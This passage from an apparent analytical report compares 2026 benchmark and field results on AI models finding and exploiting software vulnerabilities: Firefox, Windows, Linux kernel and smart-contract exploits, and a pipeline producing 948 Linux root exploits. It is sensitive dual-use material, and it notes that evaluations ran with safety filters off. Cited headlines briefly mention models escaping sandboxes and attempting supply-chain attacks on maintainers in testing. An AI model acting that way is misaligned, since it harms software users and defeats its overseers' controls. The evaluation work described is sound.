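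Agents also captured many flags without using the assigned bug. Mythos Preview captured 226 in all and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a much smaller gap than in their official scores. Often the agent noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. Sometimes it decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and looked for another. The official score is the better measure of whether a particular bug is exploitable, but a real attacker can use any bug that works. The totals may include some flags captured through flaws the models already knew about, since the targets were old versions of public software.

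The top two models were not tested and scored in quite the same way. Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, and only a Claude-based judge scored its runs. Two judges scored GPT-5.5's runs, and human reviewers handled disagreements. When people checked 58 of the judges' decisions, they found that the Claude judge had wrongly credited two exploits that used an unrelated bug. Errors at that rate would not erase a lead of 37 tasks.

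The AI companies' safety filters were off in all these runs. With OpenAI's default filters on and the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and the filters usually blocked it before it had used any tools. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can do for someone who has unfiltered access or finds a way around the filters.

### The same bugs with defences on

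Wang and colleagues then reran each model on the tasks it had solved, this time with standard mitigations switched on. All the targets had address randomisation. Ordinary programs also had stack canaries, V8 had the heap sandbox, and the kernel had limits on user namespaces. The percentages below are survival rates, the share of these tasks that the model solved again.

| Target | Mythos Preview: off → on | Survival | GPT-5.5: off → on | Survival |
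|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 → 25 | 23% | 71 → 10 | 14% |
| V8 | 38 → 17 | 45% | 27 → 3 | 11% |
| Linux kernel | 12 → 3 | 25% | 22 → 8 | 36% |
| All | 157 → 45 | 29% | 120 → 21 | 17.5% |

With the defences on, GPT-5.4 fell from 54 successes to 3, and the weaker models fell to zero. The defences also widened the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview solved 1.3 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 without them and 2.1 times as many with them. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on the kernel both with and without the defences, although the numbers there are small.

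Mythos Preview's 29% covers only bugs that the model had already exploited under easier conditions, which are probably the more exploitable ones, so it likely overstates the model's chance of exploiting a bug in hardened software. Dividing the 45 successes by all 898 bugs gives 5%, and the same calculation for GPT-5.5 gives 2.3%. Those percentages are minimums, because neither model tried the remaining bugs with defences on, and a second attempt might have solved a few. The 898 also include bugs that nobody could exploit, and there are presumably more of those with defences on.

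The fall from 157 to 45 may also overstate the effect of the defences. An agent that exploits a bug once may fail on a second try under identical conditions. If it succeeds on a typical solved bug two times in three, a rerun with no changes would lose about a third of the successes. Some of the 112 lost exploits were probably due to this variation between runs.

The tests were more forgiving than a real attack in at least one respect. Some agents beat address randomisation by repeatedly guessing the few unknown parts of an address, and they could reset the target after a crash. On a victim's machine, repeated crashes might expose the attack. The reruns also left out defences such as control-flow integrity and memory tagging, which some current devices use.

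Results also depend heavily on how researchers chose the bugs. With the heap sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of ExploitBench's 41 V8 bugs (44%), but only 17 of ExploitGym's 185 (9%). The ExploitGym figure is a minimum, and ExploitBench provided the patch and three attempts, but the bugs also differed. ExploitBench's came from a list of V8 bugs of interest to exploit writers, while many of ExploitGym's came from Google's automated fuzzing. Wang and colleagues found that bugs reported by people were easier to exploit than those found by the fuzzer, which often produces crashes with little security value. An AI system that finds thousands of crashes may be finding bugs more like the fuzzer's.

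### From a crash to control of the kernel

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the step where agents often fail. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. Each task requires the agent to build only one specified primitive, such as revealing where the kernel is in memory or writing a chosen value to a chosen address, and not to take over the machine. The checker picks new values for each task, so a crash or a lucky write doesn't count.

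Agents were given a description and the patch for each of the 25 Linux tasks. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, triggered the flaw or a related fault on 21 tasks and built the required primitive on 14. GPT-5.4 triggered the flaw or a related fault on 17 and built the primitive on 5. Most of GPT-5.4's failures came after it had found a way to the bug. In 12 of the 20, it had already reached the vulnerable code or caused a fault.

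A working PoC helped considerably. When Jang and colleagues supplied one, Opus 4.6 built the primitive on 23 of the 25 Linux tasks, and GPT-5.4 on 12. The PoC can show which objects in memory are involved and in what order to use them, which an agent would otherwise have to work out. On the 20 Windows tasks, Opus 4.6's score rose from 1 to 8. These lower scores don't show that Windows itself is harder to exploit, because the Windows tasks all required an arbitrary write, which no Linux task did, and the agents had no source code for them.

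The results also varied from run to run and between harnesses. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 five more times on the Linux tasks with a PoC. It solved 8 to 13 tasks in each run, and 21 different tasks across the five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 Linux tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 10 in another harness, OpenCode, with the same instructions and tools. An attacker can try several times and choose whichever harness works best, so the score from a single run may underestimate what a model could do in practice.

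KEX-bench did not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, which solved 12 and 22 of ExploitGym's kernel tasks, respectively. The older Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 solved one each. The KEX-bench results therefore describe how agents fail well, but they are a poor estimate of how often the best models failed by late 2026.

Anthropic's own tests give a better idea of what the stronger models can do. For *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues gave several Claude models recent security patches and had them work backwards to the flaws. Mythos Preview produced 18 crashes from 21 Windows kernel patches, then wrote 8 exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no exploits.

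Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. It gained arbitrary read and write access to kernel memory and found the kernel's location, but it couldn't combine these steps to escalate its privileges. The two models were about equally good at reproducing bugs, but only one could complete an exploit against a live copy of Windows with kernel mitigations in place. Producing the crashes cost about $2,200 and the exploits another $15,700, or roughly $2,000 per successful exploit.

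Xiao and colleagues saw a similar difference with 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview crashed the vulnerable version for 14 of them and wrote exploits for 8, while Opus 4.8 crashed it for 11 and wrote exploits for 2. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all 8 in about 12 hours, far less than the 22-day median in the RAND study. The times are not equivalent, however, because these exploits ran against the engine alone, outside the browser and its sandbox, while RAND measured the time to a fully functioning exploit.

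Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of them, but escalated privileges with only one in the "unlikely" category. The ratings would have been a poor guide to which flaws the model could reproduce.

### Smart contracts

An attacker does not have to get past memory defences to exploit a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money according to fixed rules. Its vulnerabilities are often logic bugs, which an attacker exploits by making transactions that the contract wrongly accepts.

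SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with outside researchers, requires a model to find a vulnerability in each smart contract and then use it to steal funds in a simulation. Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version with 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after January 1, 2026, which is later than the training data of any model they tested. Mythos Preview had eight attempts at each contract and exploited all 12. Its simulated thefts were worth $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model's.

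This perfect score isn't directly comparable with 17.5% on ExploitGym, because somebody had already stolen money through each of the 12 flaws, so all of them were known to be exploitable. The dollar totals also depend heavily on a few valuable contracts. Only one other model exploited a contract called Truebit, and no other model exploited one called Makina. But Mythos Preview had to find the flaws itself, whereas ExploitGym gives its agents the flaws to exploit. As with logic bugs in other software, finding the flaw may take most of the effort.

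### Scores from September 2026

Newer models have made much of the evidence from May out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the scores below for tests of the model's ability to exploit bugs it was given. The last column covers a newer set of V8 bugs, and a dash means that OpenAI published no score.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | V8 bugs from June–August 2026 |
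|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

The scores for the two Fable models come from Mythos, Anthropic's name for the same models with fewer safeguards.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the ExploitBench score pools the capabilities a model shows over five attempts at each bug. Astra's perfect score therefore means that it demonstrated every capability, including code execution, at least once on every bug. The May finding that only Mythos Preview could execute code in the standard harness no longer reflects what AI can do. The other models' pooled scores, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5%, don't show how many bugs they fully exploited, because a model also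 earns credit for reaching the earlier stages.

Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, more than twice the 17.5% that Mythos Preview scored in May. If only 60–70% of the bugs are exploitable, Astra solved 61–71% of the exploitable ones. Some of the increase may come from looser limits, because OpenAI let Astra and Sol run as long as they needed. According to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI runs its own implementations of both benchmarks, so small differences from other published scores mean little.

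Astra's lead over the best earlier models is smaller than it appears in the table once specialised models are included. GPT-5.5-Cyber had already scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, well above the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI found in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than both.

Old bugs are also weaker test material because a model's training data may have included descriptions of them. ExploitBench's random numbers and rearranged memory stop a model from copying a fixed answer, but they can't stop it from reusing an exploit's general design. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Agents had to execute code both in V8 and in official releases of Chrome for Linux. Astra had a 39% success rate and also found and used two zero-days during the test.

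The drop from 100% to 39% can't be attributed to memorisation alone. The newer test counts only code execution as success, its targets include complete Chrome releases, and some of its bugs may not permit code execution. The older score also uses the best of five attempts, while the 39% appears to be an average over repeated attempts, since 39% of 20 bugs is not a whole number.

The newer test also casts some doubt on an argument in Lee and Brumley's paper. Failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit, so they reasonably concluded that models stopped because they could not reason further, not because they ran out of turns. But OpenAI attributes Sol's 5.5% on the newer bugs to the same limit, and reports 11.5% at similar settings when the model hit fewer limits. A turn limit that hardly affected the May models could hold back later models that can use more time.

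OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classifies Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI says that in expert-led assessments run without production safeguards, Astra could execute code in hardened browsers and escalate privileges on hardened operating systems.

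*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports less dramatic results. Irregular set the agent goals on current software and devices without planting flaws or prescribing a route. Astra achieved 86 of the 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult group. Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In one success, Astra executed code in a common browser's JavaScript engine using a flaw it had found itself. For that test, Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which an attacker would ordinarily also have to escape.

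## Have finding bugs and exploiting them improved at the same pace?

In early 2026, researchers tested how well two successive Claude models could find and exploit bugs in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding bugs but almost useless at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was better at both, and it improved proportionally much more at exploitation. The best-known numbers from these tests are a poor measure of that gain because they are counts of different things.

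### Opus 4.6: 22 vulnerabilities and two exploits

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search of the current version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 began with the browser's JavaScript engine and reported its first memory-safety bug after twenty minutes. While the researchers were confirming that bug and writing it up, the model found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. By the end, the team had scanned nearly 6,000 source files and sent Mozilla 112 reports.

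The two-week search uncovered 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high severity. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that all 112 reports from the search were true positives, which they could confirm with a sanitiser. Some of the 112 bugs had no bearing on security.

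The team then asked the model to exploit the bugs it had found. To succeed, it had to read and write a file on the target machine, which JavaScript on a web page cannot ordinarily do. Several hundred runs, costing about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Ben Asher and colleagues called them crude because they worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's defences, most importantly the sandbox. In an ordinary copy of Firefox, the sandbox would have contained the attack.

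They concluded that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one, which favoured defenders. They also thought the gap was unlikely to last long. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview a month later.

### Mythos Preview: 271 bugs and 181 exploits

Carlini and colleagues repeated the exploit test with Mythos Preview and reported 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. In 29 more runs, Mythos Preview gained control of a processor register, which is a partial success.

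The 181 successes are separate runs, not different bugs. Anthropic describes the set-up in Mythos Preview's system card, the report of test results it publishes with a new model. Researchers sorted the crashes that Opus 4.6 had found into 50 categories and ran Mythos Preview five times on each, for 250 runs. The model started from the assigned category but could look through the others and choose the most promising bug. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs. Mythos Preview exploited four distinct bugs in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably.

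Anthropic also ran the test without the crashes from the two bugs the model relied on most. According to *Firefox 147*, an outside transcription of the system card's charts, the rate of full code execution fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. The model still gained at least partial control in 85% of runs, so it made progress on other bugs but rarely achieved full code execution.

The number of successful runs therefore rose about ninetyfold, while the number of exploitable bugs rose from one to four. An attacker who needs only one way in would care more about the rise in successful runs, because it shows that the model could reliably pick out a good bug and complete the exploit. The number of exploitable bugs is more useful for estimating how many of a thousand AI-found bugs will become exploits.

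The test environment imitated the Firefox process that handles web content, again without the process sandbox and other defences. This is easy to miss in the announcement, because Carlini and colleagues write that the zero-day exploits they discuss ran on systems with all defences enabled, and explain in a footnote that the 181 Firefox exploits did not.

Mozilla, meanwhile, had been using the model to look for new bugs. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes Mozilla's announcement that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, according to its longer account, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

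These ratings don't show how many of the bugs an attacker could use. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits. It rates a bug high if ordinary browsing could trigger it and the bug produces certain symptoms, such as an improper memory access reported by a sanitiser. Mozilla assumes that any such bug might be exploitable with enough effort. This policy is sensible because Mozilla has to fix the bugs anyway, and proving one harmless would take longer than repairing it. Mozilla adds that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. Many of the new bugs were sandbox escapes, which are useful only as a later step in an exploit chain.

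| Count | Model | What it counts | Defences in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Opus 4.6 | Vulnerabilities found | None to overcome, since the task was only to find bugs |
| 2 | Opus 4.6 | Successful runs out of several hundred | No sandbox; some other defences also removed |
| 271 | Mythos Preview (early version) | Security bugs fixed in Firefox 150 | None to overcome, as above |
| 181 | Mythos Preview | Successful runs out of 250, using four bugs | No sandbox; some other defences also removed |

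The rise from 22 to 271 is about twelvefold, but the better model accounts for only part of it. After Anthropic's first reports in February, Mozilla built its own system for running models in parallel across many virtual machines, each searching a particular file. Before it switched models, Mozilla had found what it called an impressive number of unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6. It credits the improvement to more capable models and to better techniques for using them. It doesn't report running the two models on the same code with the same budget.

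Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, with more than 100 people contributing code. But The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

### Scoring both abilities in one test

The two models had different discovery tasks in the Firefox comparison, which makes their results harder to compare. They had the same task in an internal Anthropic test that draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a program. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control of the program's flow of instructions.

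Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes in the bottom two tiers and one in the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the bottom two tiers and a handful in the next two, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. Discovery therefore more than doubled, while full control, the most serious outcome, went from zero cases to ten.

Exploitation improved proportionally more than bug finding, but Mythos Preview still found far more bugs than it could exploit. It added more than 300 crashes but only ten full takeovers, and over 98% of its crashes fell short of the top tier.

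One reason exploitation can improve so suddenly is that an exploit takes many steps, all of which have to work. Suppose that an exploit needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. (These numbers are invented.) If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about once in 165 attempts. If a better model gets each step right 90% of the time, the chance becomes

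0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The model succeeds at each step only one and a half times as often as before, but it finishes the whole task nearly 60 times as often. A task with one or two steps would show a much smaller gain. This arithmetic is simplified, since a model writing a real exploit can retry a failed step or choose another route. Still, it fits the near misses in the previous section, where Opus 4.8 obtained the separate pieces of a Windows exploit but couldn't put them together.

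Mythos Preview also failed to exploit some of the bugs it found. It found memory-safety bugs in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. It did write exploits for attackers who already had an account on the machine, and nearly a dozen of these exploits chained two to four vulnerabilities. It also found a bug in virtual-machine software that could let a customer's program corrupt the host computer's memory, but couldn't turn the bug into a working exploit.

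By September, Anthropic's best models had similar discovery scores on a newer version of the OSS-Fuzz test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the results below, along with a rerun of the Firefox exploit test.

| Model | Runs in which it found a bug | Programs fully taken over | Firefox exploits, out of 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
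| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |

The three models found bugs at almost the same rate, but Mythos 5.1 took control of four times as many programs as Opus 5. Discovery may still have been improving in ways the newer test doesn't measure. The test uses about 830 entry points, all with known crashing inputs, so existing tools could already reach the flaws. A model that had become better at finding subtler bugs might score no higher. The Firefox test also leaves little room for higher scores, since Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of runs.

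Some of the difference between Opus 5 and the Mythos models comes from Anthropic's decision to avoid training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, which SecurityWeek reported in July. Opus 5 still wrote 131 Firefox exploits when tested without safeguards, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues also say they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Withholding specialised training may therefore slow progress in exploitation without stopping it.

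### From a published patch to an exploit

The n-day study by Xiao and colleagues tested several generations of models on the same patches. It measured how well they could reproduce and exploit known bugs, but not how well they could find bugs from scratch.

The models learned to reproduce bugs before they learned to exploit them. On the 18 Firefox patches, crashes rose from 2 with Opus 4.5 to 11 with Opus 4.8, but exploits rose only from zero to 2. On the 21 Windows kernel patches, where the models had no source code, even Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 produced 13 crashes each, but only Mythos Preview completed any exploits. It wrote 8 for each set of patches. Someone who tracked only crashes would have seen steady progress but missed the jump in exploits, which mattered most to an attacker.

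Reliability improved too. In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts at reproducing each of the 18 Firefox bugs. Mythos Preview reproduced 7 of them on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so for only one.

Mythos Preview caused its first Firefox crash in about 12 minutes, its thirteenth within 40 minutes, and its fourteenth after roughly three hours. The first Windows crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours. These times are from the fastest of three attempts on each bug, so a single attempt would often take longer.

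To show how long human exploit development takes, Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 n-day vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. They also mention WannaCry, the worm that spread 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017. Comparing these times with the 12 hours that Mythos Preview needed for its Firefox exploits overstates how much labour the model saved. WannaCry's 59 days include any time when nobody was working on an exploit, and the Mandiant figure probably does too, while the models worked continuously on a bug that someone had given them. Mythos Preview also exploited fewer than half of the patched flaws in either set, whereas the human timings cover only vulnerabilities that somebody did exploit.

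How quickly an exploit can be written compared with how quickly a fix can be distributed matters more to defenders. The Firefox patches took a median of 19 days to reach users after appearing in Mozilla's public source code. Mythos Preview could have completed its first exploit within an hour of the fix appearing there, though an attacker would also have needed a sandbox escape.

In March, Opus 4.6 produced crude exploits for a stripped-down Firefox at about $2,000 each. Three months later, Xiao and colleagues paid about the same per exploit for Mythos Preview to take full control of a live Windows machine with kernel mitigations in place. The later exploits achieved much more against a better-defended target, although the starting points differed.

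### Seven months ahead of trend

In June 2026, Epoch AI tried to measure the jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index, the Cyber-ECI. This kind of index gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, chosen to fit the published results as closely as possible. Models tested on different benchmarks can then be compared.

The scores had risen roughly in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a score that the line would have reached about seven months later. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead of trend, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

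Epoch AI takes this as evidence of a major advance in exploit development, because most of the benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. Much of the lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, the smart-contract tests and a set of simulated computer networks. But the index also measures other skills. The smart-contract tests also require the model to find the flaw, the simulated networks test whole attacks, and one benchmark is purely defensive. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest achievable score for some benchmarks, such as 65% for ExploitGym, though the results barely changed with any ceiling of 50% or more.

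No similar index exists for discovery, because models already scored close to the maximum on every public benchmark that Epoch AI found for finding bugs in source code. Epoch AI used official vulnerability records instead. Across 21 major organisations, the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.6 times in May.

These figures measure how many vulnerabilities people found and recorded, which depends on how hard they looked. As a rough approximation,

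vulnerabilities found = money spent × vulnerabilities found per dollar

A 3.6-fold increase could come from spending 3.6 times as much, even if the model were no better. Spending certainly rose, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free usage through Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had its own programme. Epoch AI therefore judged it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget.

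The records can also undercount bugs, because Mozilla groups the ones it finds internally. It filed 316 of those fixed in Firefox 150 under three public identifiers, so a count of identifiers would almost entirely miss the largest published success of AI bug-finding in a browser.

Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview is better at discovery mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. Its skill at exploitation probably helps with both, since a working exploit proves that a bug is real and serious. Carlini and colleagues describe an overflow that the model found in the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. The model's exploit worked because the compiler had left the stack canary out of that function. If they had only read the source code, they might have assumed that a canary would block the overflow. Better exploitation can therefore make discovery more useful, even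 if the model finds no more bugs.

### The case for discovery as the larger advance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, came to the opposite conclusion. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities as Mythos Preview's most significant advance, citing the growth in the number found. An AI model first found an unknown vulnerability in 2024, and reports from most of 2025 gave counts in the single or double digits. Opus 4.6 found more than 500 in early 2026, and Anthropic then said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high or critical severity.

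The figure of thousands is partly an extrapolation. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and Carlini and colleagues applied that result to the rest. The sample gives good reason to believe that most of the reports are sound, but we can learn little from it about whether Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finding bugs or just had more chances to find them.

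IAPS puts the cost of running Mythos Preview at roughly five times that of Opus 4.6, which weakens its own case. On the OSS-Fuzz test, the newer model caused only a little over twice as many crashes per run, so if both models used similar amounts of text per run, Mythos Preview found fewer crashes per dollar. That calculation is rough, and it ignores bugs that Opus 4.6 might never find at any price. But adjusting for cost doesn't cancel out the improvement in exploitation, because Mythos Preview took over ten programs completely and Opus 4.6 took over none.

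IAPS makes a stronger case about the consequences. Its main concern is that defenders can't apply patches as fast as AI systems find flaws, and for that problem the total number of bugs matters more than which model found them or how much finding them cost. IAPS also describes Mythos Preview as significantly better than earlier models at generating exploits, so it differs from Epoch AI mostly in emphasis.

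### Did small models already find the same bugs?

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argues that much of the ability to find bugs was already widely available. He took bugs that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and asked small, cheap models to assess it. All eight models he tested spotted the FreeBSD overflow, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (fragments of text). Fort's company, AISLE, runs an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that the system around a model matters more than the model itself.

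The models had an easier task than Mythos Preview because Fort gave them the function, which Mythos Preview had to find by searching hundreds of files. They did worse on a subtler bug in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one model recovered the full chain of reasoning, and another labeled the code robust.

A more serious problem is that most of the models couldn't reliably tell the vulnerable FreeBSD function from the corrected version. After a reader's challenge, Fort ran a follow-up test that gave six models both versions, three times each. All six flagged the vulnerable version every time, but three also flagged the corrected version every time, and only one recognised it as safe in all three runs. A model that flags both versions hasn't shown that it can detect the bug. Fort acknowledges this and argues that a well-designed system around the model must filter out such errors.

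AISLE's record is better evidence for his view. Its system, which uses models from several companies, has found more than 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025. Fifteen of these were in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including all 12 announced in one of its security releases. So AI systems were finding important bugs in heavily examined software well before Mythos Preview.

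Fort draws the line between discovery and exploitation about where Epoch AI does. Given details of FreeBSD's defences, the small models could explain why the overflow was exploitable and suggest an approach. None proposed the method that Mythos Preview used to fit a large attack into a small space, and Fort didn't test whether their alternatives worked. He says this kind of engineering is where Mythos-class models "genuinely" stand apart.

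### One new vulnerability in curl

The strongest scepticism came from Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he reports that a Mythos Preview scan of the project's roughly 176,000 lines of code listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with few false alarms.

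Earlier AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems at a more advanced level than its predecessors, and concluded that the excitement about it was primarily marketing. He still considers AI bug-finding in general significantly better than traditional code analysis.

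The curl result is good evidence that earlier tools were already effective, but weaker evidence about how they compare with Mythos Preview, because they searched first and found the easier bugs. One scan of a project that had already been searched can't establish Epoch AI's inference that the earlier tools seem to have found everything Mythos Preview would otherwise have found. While Stenberg was still writing his post, he received more reports of suspected problems from human researchers, who now use AI extensively. Firefox had also been through a round of AI scanning before Mozilla tried Mythos Preview, which still found 271 bugs. But Firefox is a much larger program than curl, and Mozilla searched it with a purpose-built system instead of a single scan.

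Stenberg did not test exploitation, so his experience does not cast doubt on the results on Firefox exploits or Windows patches. But it is a good reason not to treat those results as proof that AI has improved as much at finding bugs.

### Progress in the autumn

Both abilities continued to improve after the September tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic's November model was better at finding vulnerabilities than its predecessor, so discovery kept improving even though scores on the OSS-Fuzz test had been flat.

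The change in exploitation was easier to see. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (October 2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased research model developed. One executed code in Chrome after a single click by the victim, and another one-click attack worked against Safari. The model also bypassed the Android lock screen, developed a remote denial-of-service attack on Windows, and achieved remote code execution on Linux without any action by the victim. In April, Mythos Preview had found remotely triggerable Linux bugs but failed to exploit any of them.

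## How many AI-found Linux bugs became working exploits, and at what cost?

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes a system of AI agents that searches the Linux kernel for bugs, tries to turn each one into an exploit, and writes a patch. In one mid-October run, the agents reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and built local privilege escalation exploits for 948 of them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Unlike a list of successful attacks, such as the five in Anthropic's October post, these figures include the failures, so they show how often AI-found bugs became exploits for one class of target.

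OpenAI had not yet released the model used. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work. OpenAI released it to a small group of approved customers on November 5.

### How the pipeline works

The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) lists five stages in OpenAI's pipeline. First, agents pick out security-relevant parts of the kernel that an ordinary user can reach and search them for flaws. The second stage tries to trigger each suspected flaw on a kernel running in an isolated environment and saves the evidence. In the third, agents test whether the bug lets them read secret kernel memory or take full control of the machine, and write an exploit if it does. Agents then write a patch. Finally, a security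 researcher reviews the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity before OpenAI reports the bug to the kernel's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes to accept.

The agents searched 2.8 million lines of code, or about 7% of the kernel, according to OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), a Russian news report. Scaling up the 948 bugs in proportion would not reliably estimate how many such bugs the whole kernel contains, because the agents chose the code where they expected to find them.

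The second stage separates discovery from exploitation. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026), which announced a programme to help open-source projects, warned that the company's models "produce a high volume of false positives". A suspected flaw is much less likely to be a false positive if an agent has triggered it on a running kernel.

### From 2,308 candidates to 948 exploits

The last column divides the cost of the whole run by the number in each row.

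| Result | Number | Share of candidates | Share of reproduced bugs | Cost of run ÷ number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 2,308 | 100% | – | $526 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 | 75% | 100% | $704 |
| Distinct bugs with a root exploit | 948 | 41% | 55% | $1,280 |

The agents failed to reproduce 584 candidates, about a quarter. Some of these were presumably false alarms, and others may have been real bugs that the agents couldn't trigger.

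The agents turned 55% of the reproduced bugs into root exploits. They also wrote PoCs for 291 vulnerabilities that leak information. If no bug is in both groups, 72% of the reproduced bugs led to a root exploit or an information leak, and 485 led to neither.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the agents wrote 1,169 working exploits, and OpenAI compared the variants and the fixes they required to identify 948 separate vulnerabilities. This makes the 948 figure much more informative than the 181 Firefox exploits in the previous section, which came from only four bugs. If the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities still include duplicates, the real conversion rate is higher than 55%. Dividing the 1,169 exploits by 1,724 gives a rough upper figure of 68%.

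The 41% rate applies to bugs that the agents looked for in code an ordinary user can reach. Crashes found by a fuzzer would probably become exploits less often. The rate also depends on the pipeline's standard for a candidate. If the agents had reported 5,000 candidates under a looser standard and produced the same 948 exploits, the rate would have been 19%, even though they were just as good at exploitation.

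### What the $1,280 covers

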